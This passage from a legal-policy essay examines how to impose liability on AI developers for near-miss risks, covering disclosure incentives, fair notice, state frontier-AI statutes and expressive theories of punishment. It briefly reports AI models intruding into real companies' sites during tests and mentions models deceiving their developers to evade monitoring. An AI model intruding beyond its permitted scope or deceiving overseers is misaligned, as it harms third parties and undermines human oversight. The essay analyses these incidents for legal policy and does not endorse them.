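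The court in *Sindell* could not tell which company had made the drug that injured the plaintiff, but after a near miss a court usually knows whose system was involved. A New York decision on the same drug, DES, is closer to what an AI developer might want. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), the court made manufacturers pay according to the risk each had created for the public. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had never taken its pills.

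*Hymowitz* shows that a court can base a company's share of the damages on risk rather than on the injury it caused. But the plaintiffs were ill, so there was a real loss to divide. The manufacturers had sold essentially the same chemical, which made market share a sensible measure of risk. AI systems differ a great deal, and the company with the most customers might have the safest one. Market share would also miss the intrusions of 2026, because they happened in tests rather than through products the companies had sold.

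A legislature could avoid having to choose defendants by charging every developer a levy. If the five developers split the $10 billion equally, each would pay $2 billion and none could complain that the others had escaped. But suppose one of them could halve its own risk by spending $500 million. That would remove $1 billion of expected harm and cut the industry's total to $9 billion. The developer's share would fall by only $200 million, so taking the precaution would leave it $300 million worse off.

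A fee like Trout's would solve this by charging each company for its own risk. But the government would have to know that risk, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

### Penalising the company that discloses

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks and from telling anyone about the ones they find. Commercial pressure already discourages disclosure, because bad news damages a company's reputation. Regulators can at least demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals, but he thinks the problem is especially serious for AI, because society depends on developers to understand dangers that nobody else is as well placed to study.

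Liability may even favour a more dangerous way of releasing a model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If customers have to use the model through the developer's own service, the service can keep records that link the model to a cyberattack. If a criminal downloads the model instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model he used. A jury deciding whether the developer was negligent could hold the riskier choice against the developer, but the developer would not have that worry under strict liability.

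So the developer that pays may be the one that was most honest. Wayte, similarly, might have escaped prosecution if he had kept quiet. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions until the company told them, so its disclosure gave them the information they would need to sue. Google, by contrast, said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which cites The Verge. Google's explanation was that the model had stopped and so was not misaligned.

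Anthropic also revised its account in a way that could help someone suing it. In July it had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. In September it concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic published this even though it might have faced lawsuits, so the threat of liability does not always keep companies quiet, though Anthropic did not face a $20 billion charge.

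A charge of that size would give developers a strong incentive to conceal intrusions. Suppose a developer with $50 billion discovers an intrusion that has a one-in-five chance of coming to light without its help. If it discloses the intrusion, it will owe $20 billion. If it says nothing, it can expect to pay $4 billion on average. To remove the incentive to conceal, a court would have to charge $100 billion for a concealed intrusion, twice what the developer has.

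The law could instead give credit for disclosure. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA safety programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. But a large discount for AI developers would weaken deterrence. The developer in the example can expect to lose at most $10 billion, a fifth of everything it has, by staying silent, so the award after disclosure could be no higher than that if the developer is to come forward. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the expected payment would be $1 billion, half of the expected harm.

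Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that injure someone and fail to discover or disclose the incident, or that never hired independent investigators. In some cases, he would consider making directors personally liable, which would help when the company has too little money to fear a larger award. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after neglecting a precaution that a comparable company had taken, so the case would include a comparison with competitors. But he doubts that any such change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

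A legal duty to report would at least prevent developers from lawfully saving money by staying silent. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A reporting duty would also need outside checks, because even a company willing to report can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review overlooked a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only while gathering records for METR to examine. If every developer had to open its records to outside examination, officials could compare developers' risks before deciding whom to charge, and would depend less on which victim sued or which company had confessed.

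## Fair notice and punishment after the fact

Even a developer that was plainly more dangerous than its rivals could object that nobody had announced the charge when it deployed its system. Suppose the company in Weil's clinical trial example deployed its system in December 2026, and a state court adopted his proposal in 2029 while deciding the participants' lawsuit. The company might say it did not know its conduct was punishable. It might admit it knew, but say nobody could have foreseen a $2 billion bill. Or it might say that publishing the rule in advance would not have helped, because the bill depends on a probability that a jury chose after the event. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

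### What is wrong with retroactive law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described law as an attempt to govern people's conduct by rules. Nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet, so in Fuller's view, a government that punishes people under a rule it made after they acted has failed at the basic task of lawmaking.

Fuller accepted that some retroactive laws do good. In one of his examples, a state requires a special stamp on every marriage licence, but the press that prints the stamps breaks down and couples marry without them. A later statute that declares their marriages valid is retroactive but welcome.

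He also denied that people who rely on the law have a right to keep it unchanged. The US Supreme Court, in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), quoted his warning that such a right would leave the law "ossified forever". The Court gave the example of a ban on gambling, which harms someone who has begun to build a casino but does not punish her for having started. By the same reasoning, a developer that spent billions training a model can object only to paying for risks it has already taken, not to a legislature's announcement that deploying the model will cost more from next year.

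### Whether the developer knew its conduct was punishable

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make an act criminal, or increase the punishment for it, after somebody has done it. The Supreme Court applies that ban only to penal legislation, so the ban does not directly stop a state court from changing the law of damages.

Courts can also deny people fair notice. In March 1960, two Black college students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore, which served Black customers in every other department, and refused to leave. State law made it a crime to enter land after the owner had forbidden it, but nobody had forbidden them to enter. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the statute to cover people who stayed after the owner told them to go. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964),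 holding that when a court unforeseeably expands a criminal statute and applies the new reading to past conduct, it works just like an ex post facto law.

Some of the reasoning in *Bouie* would help an AI developer. The justices thought that a narrow, precise statute could mislead people more than a vague one, because a vague one at least warns them that it might apply. The American rule on punitive damages is fairly clear in requiring malice or recklessness, so in 2026 a merely careless developer had good reason to think it was safe from punishment. The students had testified at one point that they meant to get arrested, but the Supreme Court thought this irrelevant, because fair warning depends on the law rather than on what a particular defendant expected. By that test, Weil's papers would not count as notice even if the developer's lawyers had read them all.

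*Bouie* concerned crimes, however, and the Court later narrowed it. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in Tennessee in May 1994, and the victim died 15 months later. An old common law rule prevented a murder conviction if the victim survived more than a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in Rogers's case and upheld his conviction. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the US Supreme Court allowed this, 5–4. It reasoned that the common law has to evolve, and that applying a change to past conduct is unfair only if the change was "unexpected and indefensible" given the earlier law.

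No Tennessee court had ever decided a murder case on the basis of the year-and-a-day rule, and most places that had recently considered the rule had abandoned it. By contrast, courts regularly apply the requirement of malice or recklessness, which Weil himself calls long-standing. A court could use economic arguments to defend dropping the requirement, but few developers would have expected the change.

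Supporters of the charge can answer that judge-made tort law has always applied to past conduct, because a court can decide a new question only when someone brings a dispute about something that has already happened. The rule in *Hymowitz*, for example, did not exist when the manufacturers sold their DES pills.

This is a good argument for compensation. If a patient is already ill, somebody has to bear the loss, and sparing the company leaves it with the patient. The argument is much weaker for the further $20 million for each trial participant, because participants would still receive $100,000 each for their injuries if the court kept the old rule for this case. The court could also announce the new rule for future deployments only, as American courts occasionally do, though plaintiffs would then have less reason to pay lawyers to argue for it.

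A developer that knowingly risked people's lives has less reason to complain. People know that firing a rifle across a crowded park is wrong, even in a country with no law against endangerment. The developer also had legal notice, because recklessness already exposed it to punitive damages and possibly to prosecution under American law. But Weil would also make developers pay when they were only negligent or, under strict liability, not at fault at all. Those developers could fairly say that they had no notice of any punishment.

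### Whether anyone could have foreseen the amount

A company can know that its conduct is wrong without knowing what the legal consequences will be. Barbara Landgraf sued her former employer after a co-worker sexually harassed her. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims of such discrimination seek compensatory damages and, where the employer had acted with malice or reckless indifference, punitive damages. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new remedies to conduct that predated the law because Congress had not clearly called for it.

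The justices thought retroactive punitive damages would raise "a serious constitutional question" and were more troubled by them than by retroactive compensation. They saw some unfairness in increasing the damages for this kind of harassment afterwards, even though it was already unlawful. They also warned that legislators may be tempted to use retroactive laws to take revenge on unpopular groups. AI companies could easily become such a group after a frightening incident.

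Two years later, in *BMW of North America v. Gore*, the US Supreme Court (1996) held that fair notice covers the size of a penalty. BMW had repainted a new car for about $600 and sold it to Ira Gore for about $40,000 without telling him. A jury put his loss at $4,000, and the Alabama courts eventually awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The justices struck down the award as grossly excessive, because people are entitled to notice of "the severity of the penalty" as well as of the conduct that could be punished.

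The award was a thousand times Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice, which was $2,000. No court in Alabama or elsewhere appeared to have warned that BMW's policy could be punished so severely. The Supreme Court added that a large corporation has as much right to fair notice as a poor individual.

The same comparison looks worse for Weil's charge. The new state laws on catastrophic AI risk set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. Awards of $2 billion and $20 billion would be 2,000 and 20,000 times that amount. A developer's lawyers would probably emphasize this gap.

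However, *Gore* also helps Weil's supporters, because the justices treated the blameworthiness of the conduct as one guide to whether a defendant could have expected a heavy penalty. BMW's repainting had endangered nobody, and BMW could reasonably have relied on state disclosure laws in deciding what to tell customers. A company that knew it was risking 100,000 lives could not be nearly as surprised by a heavy penalty, especially if it had publicly warned of such disasters. But those warnings would show only that it knew how bad a catastrophe could be, not that it expected to pay damages for one that never happened.

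A developer would also have to guess which state's rule would apply. *Gore* prevents a state from using punitive damages to impose its policies on the whole country. If a court read this to mean it could count only the danger to its own state's residents, a state of five million people would account for about $1.25 million of the $2 billion. A federal statute would avoid this problem.

### What the law had announced by December 2026

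*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which are trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading its developer's or user's control.

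Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, making false statements about the risk, failing to report a serious incident or breaking their own plan. A developer can therefore take a catastrophic risk without owing a penalty if it writes a permissive plan, follows it and is honest.

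California's law covers some near misses, but only by requiring developers to report them. For example, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. If the company running Weil's clinical trial had developed the system itself, the system's deception might well qualify. The company would then owe up to $1 million if it failed to report the deception within 15 days, but nothing under this law for the danger itself.

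New York came closer to penalising the risk itself. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, an earlier version of its RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. The act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

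The amended RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes penalties for reporting failures and false statements. A developer that followed the negotiations would have seen the maximum penalties fall by 90% and would have had little reason to expect a penalty in the billions.

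The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses the same definition and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Its duties concern plans, audits and reports rather than the level of risk a developer may take. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published its safety documents.

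Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, so developers could learn from it only what the law might become. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, published in July 2026, sounds closer to Weil's proposal because it would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability to it. But developers would be liable only for catastrophic harm that actually happened: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Weil's clinical trial, with 100 sick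 participants and $10 million of losses, would not reach any of these thresholds.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that also deals with harm rather than risk. Weil (2025) explained in *The Case for AI Liability* that the bill would make a developer liable when its system wrongfully injures an outsider and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen the injury.

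None of the three state laws bases a charge on the size of the risk a developer ran. They also define catastrophe much more broadly than Weil does. A developer with $50 billion could pay for a $1 billion disaster, but Weil's charge is for disasters that nobody could pay for.

Developers did have some notice, however. The Supreme Court thought BMW could reasonably have read state disclosure laws as safe harbours, which would protect a company that followed them from lawsuits. California's law rules out that reading, because it leaves developers' other legal duties and existing remedies in place. The legislature also declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to Weil's principle, but it appears in a statement of the law's purpose and carries no penalty. Developers knew they could still face ordinary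 lawsuits, including claims for punitive damages if they were reckless, but a duty to publish a safety plan gave them no notice of a $2 billion charge.

### Announcing the charge in advance

Weil prefers legislation because of deterrence rather than fairness. He insists that his case for liability after the event is not a case for judge-made law. A charge that nobody expected in December 2026 could not have made anyone more careful at the time.

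Someone who cares only about deterrence therefore has little reason to insist on a surprise award. Such an award would show other developers what to expect, but a statute could do that without taking $2 billion from a company that had no chance to avoid paying. A surprise award would also weaken the best answer to the accusation of scapegoating, which is that a developer that knew the rule could have waited or made its system safer.

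Developers can, though, respond to a rule that does not exist yet. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 billion if courts adopt the charge, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they will do so in time for its case. Its expected payment is $400 million, which is still a good reason to spend money on safety. If courts promised never to apply the new rule to old conduct, that incentive would disappear, and companies might rush out their riskiest models before the law changed. Fair notice would therefore weaken deterrence, but this kind of deterrence works by making companies guess what a court will later punish, which is what Fuller objected to.

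A statute would also have to deal with systems already in use. Under *Landgraf*, a court asks whether a new law attaches new consequences to events that were complete before it passed. A developer that keeps offering a model after the law takes effect is still running the risk and can stop, so it has no good objection to paying for the risk it runs from then on. A developer that has let the public download its model cannot take it back. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such developers liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The bill would take effect 90 days after enactment, but it does not specify whether it covers models released earlier. Courts that followed *Landgraf* would probably presume that it does not cover them.

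### A probability chosen after the event

Even if a statute were well publicised, a developer would not know from it how much it might owe. Weil considers it a strength of liability that courts can assign responsibility afterwards, so people do not have to agree about the risks of AI beforehand. But to have fair notice of the penalty, a developer needs some idea of the amount before it deploys its system.

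In a separate opinion in *Gore*, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that legal standards need not be precise but must place some limit on a jury's discretion. Courts often use vague standards such as "reasonable care." Weil's formula is more definite because it specifies which numbers the jury should multiply. But a developer that understood the formula perfectly could still owe $200 million or $20 billion depending on which expert the jury believed, even before any division by the chance of a near miss.

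Weil sees an advantage in letting a jury estimate the risk after a failure. Waiting may make the estimate more accurate, but it does not make the estimate more predictable.

Ordinary defendants face uncertainty too. A careless driver does not know whether she will injure a student or a surgeon, whose lost earnings would be far higher. But after the crash, the court can examine medical bills and payslips, and the driver will usually have insurance. A jury estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable evidence.

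A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by requiring developers to estimate the risk before deployment. Large developers in California already have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The law could require each assessment to include a probability, let a regulator challenge it, and base any later charge on the resulting figure. The developer would then know what it was risking and could decide not to deploy. But it would have an incentive to propose a low number, and California's ban on false statements does not cover reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

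Compulsory insurance might produce a more accurate figure, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. Under Weil's version, a developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk, or not deploy. The developer would learn from the premium what the risk cost before taking it. But liability policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, so even a willing insurer could probably cover only half of a $20 billion charge.

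## Condemning reckless development when no one was hurt

A developer that pays an insurance premium learns what its risk costs, but not that taking the risk was wrong. Some philosophers think a large part of punishment's purpose is to tell offenders that they did wrong. On their view, a court could punish a developer for showing contempt for the people it endangered, even if none of them was harmed.

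### Punishment as condemnation

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this view its classic form in a 1965 essay, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*. He asked how a punishment differs from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, since both burden the offender. He answered, in a line quoted in *Punishment as Language*, that punishment is also "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". A company that pays $5 million for a permit to pollute may lose far more than a man who pays a $50,000 fine for fraud, but only the man has been publicly condemned.

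Feinberg thought that condemnation lets a society do things that a penalty alone cannot. If a military pilot shoots down another country's plane without orders, his government can disown the act by punishing him. If it does nothing, it seems to accept what he did. A government that had encouraged AI companies to police themselves might similarly seem to accept a reckless release if it said nothing.

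Jean Hampton, another American philosopher, argued that the victim needs the condemnation because a wrongdoer falsely claims to be worth more than the victim, and punishment denies that claim. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* illustrates this with a Texas case in which a hotel guest, Soerono Haryanto, held an employee at gunpoint, made him kneel and kiss his feet, and mocked him as a servant. The jury awarded the employee $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. On Hampton's view, compensation alone would not have denied Haryanto's claim to superiority. The punitive damages showed that the two men were equals by making Haryanto submit to a penalty at the hands of the man he had degraded.

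Marc Galanter and David Luban built their defence of punitive damages on Hampton's work. They argue that punishing a wrongdoer too leniently endorses the idea that it is all right to treat the victim badly. A federal appeals court wrote in *Kemezy v. Peters* (1996) that punitive damages express "the community's abhorrence at the defendant's act".

The evidence that punitive damages fail to deter companies matters less if punishment also has retributive aims. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, answered W. Kip Viscusi, who wanted to abolish these damages because he thought they did much harm and no good. Luban replied that the retributive aims of punishment are as important as deterrence. An award against a reckless developer could therefore be worth making even if no other developer became more careful.

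Feinberg thinks punishment expresses condemnation, and R. A. Duff adds that it should communicate that condemnation to an offender who can understand and respond. Duff thinks a court should address offenders as people who can grasp why they were wrong, in the hope that they will repent, apologise and reform. A developer might respond by opening its tests to outsiders or changing who can approve a release. If companies cannot understand blame, Duff's theory does not apply to them, but a court could still express the public's condemnation to the public itself.

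### Contempt without injury

Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger treats the stranger's life as disposable, whether or not the gun fires. Funk (2025) makes the general point by distinguishing two injuries that a crime can do to its victim: physical or emotional harm, and the wrong of giving the victim an unequal standing. A developer that knows its system might cause a catastrophe, and skips the tests to launch before a rival, puts its lead in the market ahead of other people's lives. It does this on the day of the launch, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

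This rationale also applies fairly well when a risk is spread across a large public. In Weil's clinical trial example, each person faced a one-in-40-million chance of death, which is very weak grounds for complaint. But a man who announces that he does not care whether the whole town dies insults every resident, regardless of the town's size.

It is harder to say that a developer has claimed to be superior to anyone. Haryanto wanted his victim to feel inferior, but a company racing to release a product is probably not thinking about the public at all. Its executives may believe that the product will save lives. They and their children would also die if AI wiped out humanity, so they are a little like a father who drives too fast with his family in the car.

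These points would excuse some developers, but not all. People can show contempt for others by not considering them, like a driver who never looks for pedestrians. And although the executives shared the danger with the public, they chose the gamble without giving the public an equal say, and they would collect most of the profits. Much therefore depends on why the developer ran the risk. If it gave the public's safety as much weight as its own interests, listened to outside critics and still misjudged the danger, it did not treat anyone as worth less.

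### Why condemnation requires fault

If a developer had taken every reasonable precaution, a court that condemned it for recklessness would be saying something false. Weil's charge would apply to such a developer under strict liability. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* would punish only ill will, a term it uses broadly enough to cover recklessness but not mere negligence.

*The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes, describes how Feinberg used his distinction to expose attempts to punish people while avoiding the usual legal constraints, and to explain why people tolerate strict liability when the sanction is a fine but not when it is imprisonment. A prison sentence condemns the prisoner, so it would be unjust without fault, whereas Feinberg thought a fine need not condemn anyone. If Weil's charge is like a parking ticket, a court can impose it without fault,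 but then the value of condemnation is no reason to impose it. If "punitive" damages do condemn the developer, the plaintiff should have to prove fault.

Negligence is a harder case. A moment's inattention shows little about a person's attitude toward the people it endangers. But a developer that never asked whether its system could help someone build a biological weapon may have shown the public as little regard as one that asked and ignored the answer. A supporter of the expressive view could reasonably condemn such negligence without condemning momentary lapses.

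### How much condemnation costs

The expressive view gives some guidance on the size of an award, but only by comparison with other awards. Galanter and Luban, following Hampton, give the example of light sentences for rape, which express contempt for women relative to men. By the same reasoning, a court should not punish a company less for gambling with 100,000 lives than for cheating its customers. But this comparison cannot produce a figure of $2 billion. Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein found that people rank the seriousness of wrongs fairly consistently but assign very inconsistent sums of money to them.

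Expected harm can even be a misleading measure of how severely to condemn a developer. Suppose two AI systems each carry the same chance of killing 100,000 people, one in a rich country and the other in a poor one. If juries valued the deaths by lost earnings, the expected harm would be much smaller in the poor country, and so would the charge. An economist might defend the difference, but it would be a terrible way to express condemnation, because the court would be implying that poorer people are worth less, the kind of insult Hampton thought punishment should deny.

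The developer's wealth matters too. A $2 billion charge is 4% of a $50 billion company's wealth, but only 0.2% of a $1 trillion company's. To condemn both equally, a court would probably have to charge the richer company more, even though the expected harm is the same.

It is also unclear why condemnation should include a penalty. Hart (1963), in *Law, liberty and morality*, observed that people normally condemn things in words, and asked why a solemn public statement would not be enough. Feinberg took this question seriously, and imagined a society that condemned criminals through an elaborate ritual, with music and drama, instead of imprisoning them.

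Courts can already condemn conduct at less expense to the defendant. A judge can issue a declaration, a formal ruling that the defendant violated the law or somebody's rights, without ordering any payment. A court can award nominal damages, often $1, to recognise a wrong that caused no measurable loss. It can also convict a company and impose a small fine. In the clinical trial, the company could pay the participants their $10 million, and a judge could declare that it had recklessly endangered the public. This would cost the company $2 billion less than Weil's charge.

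*Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* replies that "actions speak louder and more decisively than words". This is persuasive up to a point. In a country where an insurer once faced a $145 million verdict for mistreating its customers, a $1 award for risking mass death would seem absurd. But that reaction depends on what people are used to. *Punishment as Language* quotes Feinberg's remark about a prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him", but they do so only because people know what prisons are for.

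Duff has a different reason for adding a burden. He compares the burden to a penance, which keeps offenders' attention on what they did and lets them show that they are sorry. For an AI developer, a fitting penance might be to delay its next release while outsiders examine its safety tests. The delay could be expensive, but its cost would have no particular connection to the expected harm.

Condemnation can also cost a company business. Arthur Andersen's clients had begun to leave long before a court fined it. A declaration that an AI developer had recklessly risked the public's lives might similarly drive away customers and staff. This makes a declaration more than symbolic, though no judge could control how much damage it did.

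### When people treat a fine as a fee

A payment may also fail to condemn because the people who pay it see it as the cost of a service. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six centres, chosen at random, of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of the seventeenth week. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was as follows:

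| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have felt they should not take advantage of a generous teacher, but came to see her time as something they could buy once there was a fine. Or they may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

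In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family separately. Late arrivals rose again, most of all among families who had often been late before the fine. However, when other researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them late less often. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the effect may be less general than its fame suggests.

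The Haifa study does not show that a $2 billion charge would make AI developers more reckless. The fine in Haifa was less than 1% of the monthly daycare fee for a child, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Large companies also employ staff to compare costs, so a fine may remove less guilt there than it does for a parent who keeps a teacher waiting.

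Still, both explanations could apply to a developer in some form. An engineer who objects to a dangerous release might lose the argument once the finance department has budgeted for the charge. Developers also do not currently know the worst that could happen to them after a near miss, and they may fear a ban or the prosecution of their executives. If a statute set a formula for the charge, investors might conclude that a payment was all they had to worry about, and some developers might take risks they had previously avoided. A legislature could reduce this danger by making clear that paying the charge does not protect anyone from prosecution or an order to stop.

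Calling a payment a fine, as the bulletin-board notice in Haifa did, does not determine how people understand it. But some fines do condemn. Class notes from Pomona College give the example of parking in a space for disabled people, which costs the driver only money but makes other people angry. If the public felt that way about reckless AI development, a fairly modest fine might express it, but without that anger, calling the payment "punitive" would probably achieve little.

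### Honest disagreement about the risk

Condemnation might also make researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated afraid to say so. If a developer sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and a jury later believes an expert who puts it at 0.2%, the developer could complain that the court had condemned it for losing a scientific argument. The absence of a catastrophe would not vindicate the developer, because a catastrophe would be unlikely under either estimate.

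The best reply is that a court can condemn a company's conduct without condemning its beliefs. A doctor who thinks her colleagues exaggerate a drug's dangers may say so in a medical journal, but she may not give patients the drug without warning them of the dispute. Likewise, a developer whose actions put other people's lives at risk should allow for the possibility that its critics are right. If it thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that the expert who said 0.2% was right, it should have treated the risk as at least 0.02%, which is still enough to justify a $100 million precaution against a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

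A jury could therefore condemn a developer for refusing to run an obvious test, or for hiding a bad result, without deciding which expert was right. It would have no reason to condemn a developer that published its reasoning, invited criticism and took the precautions that its critics' estimates justified. Under strict liability, though, that developer could still owe $2 billion after a near miss, according to Weil's formula. As long as the payment was legally classed as punitive, the developer would be right to complain about the stigma.
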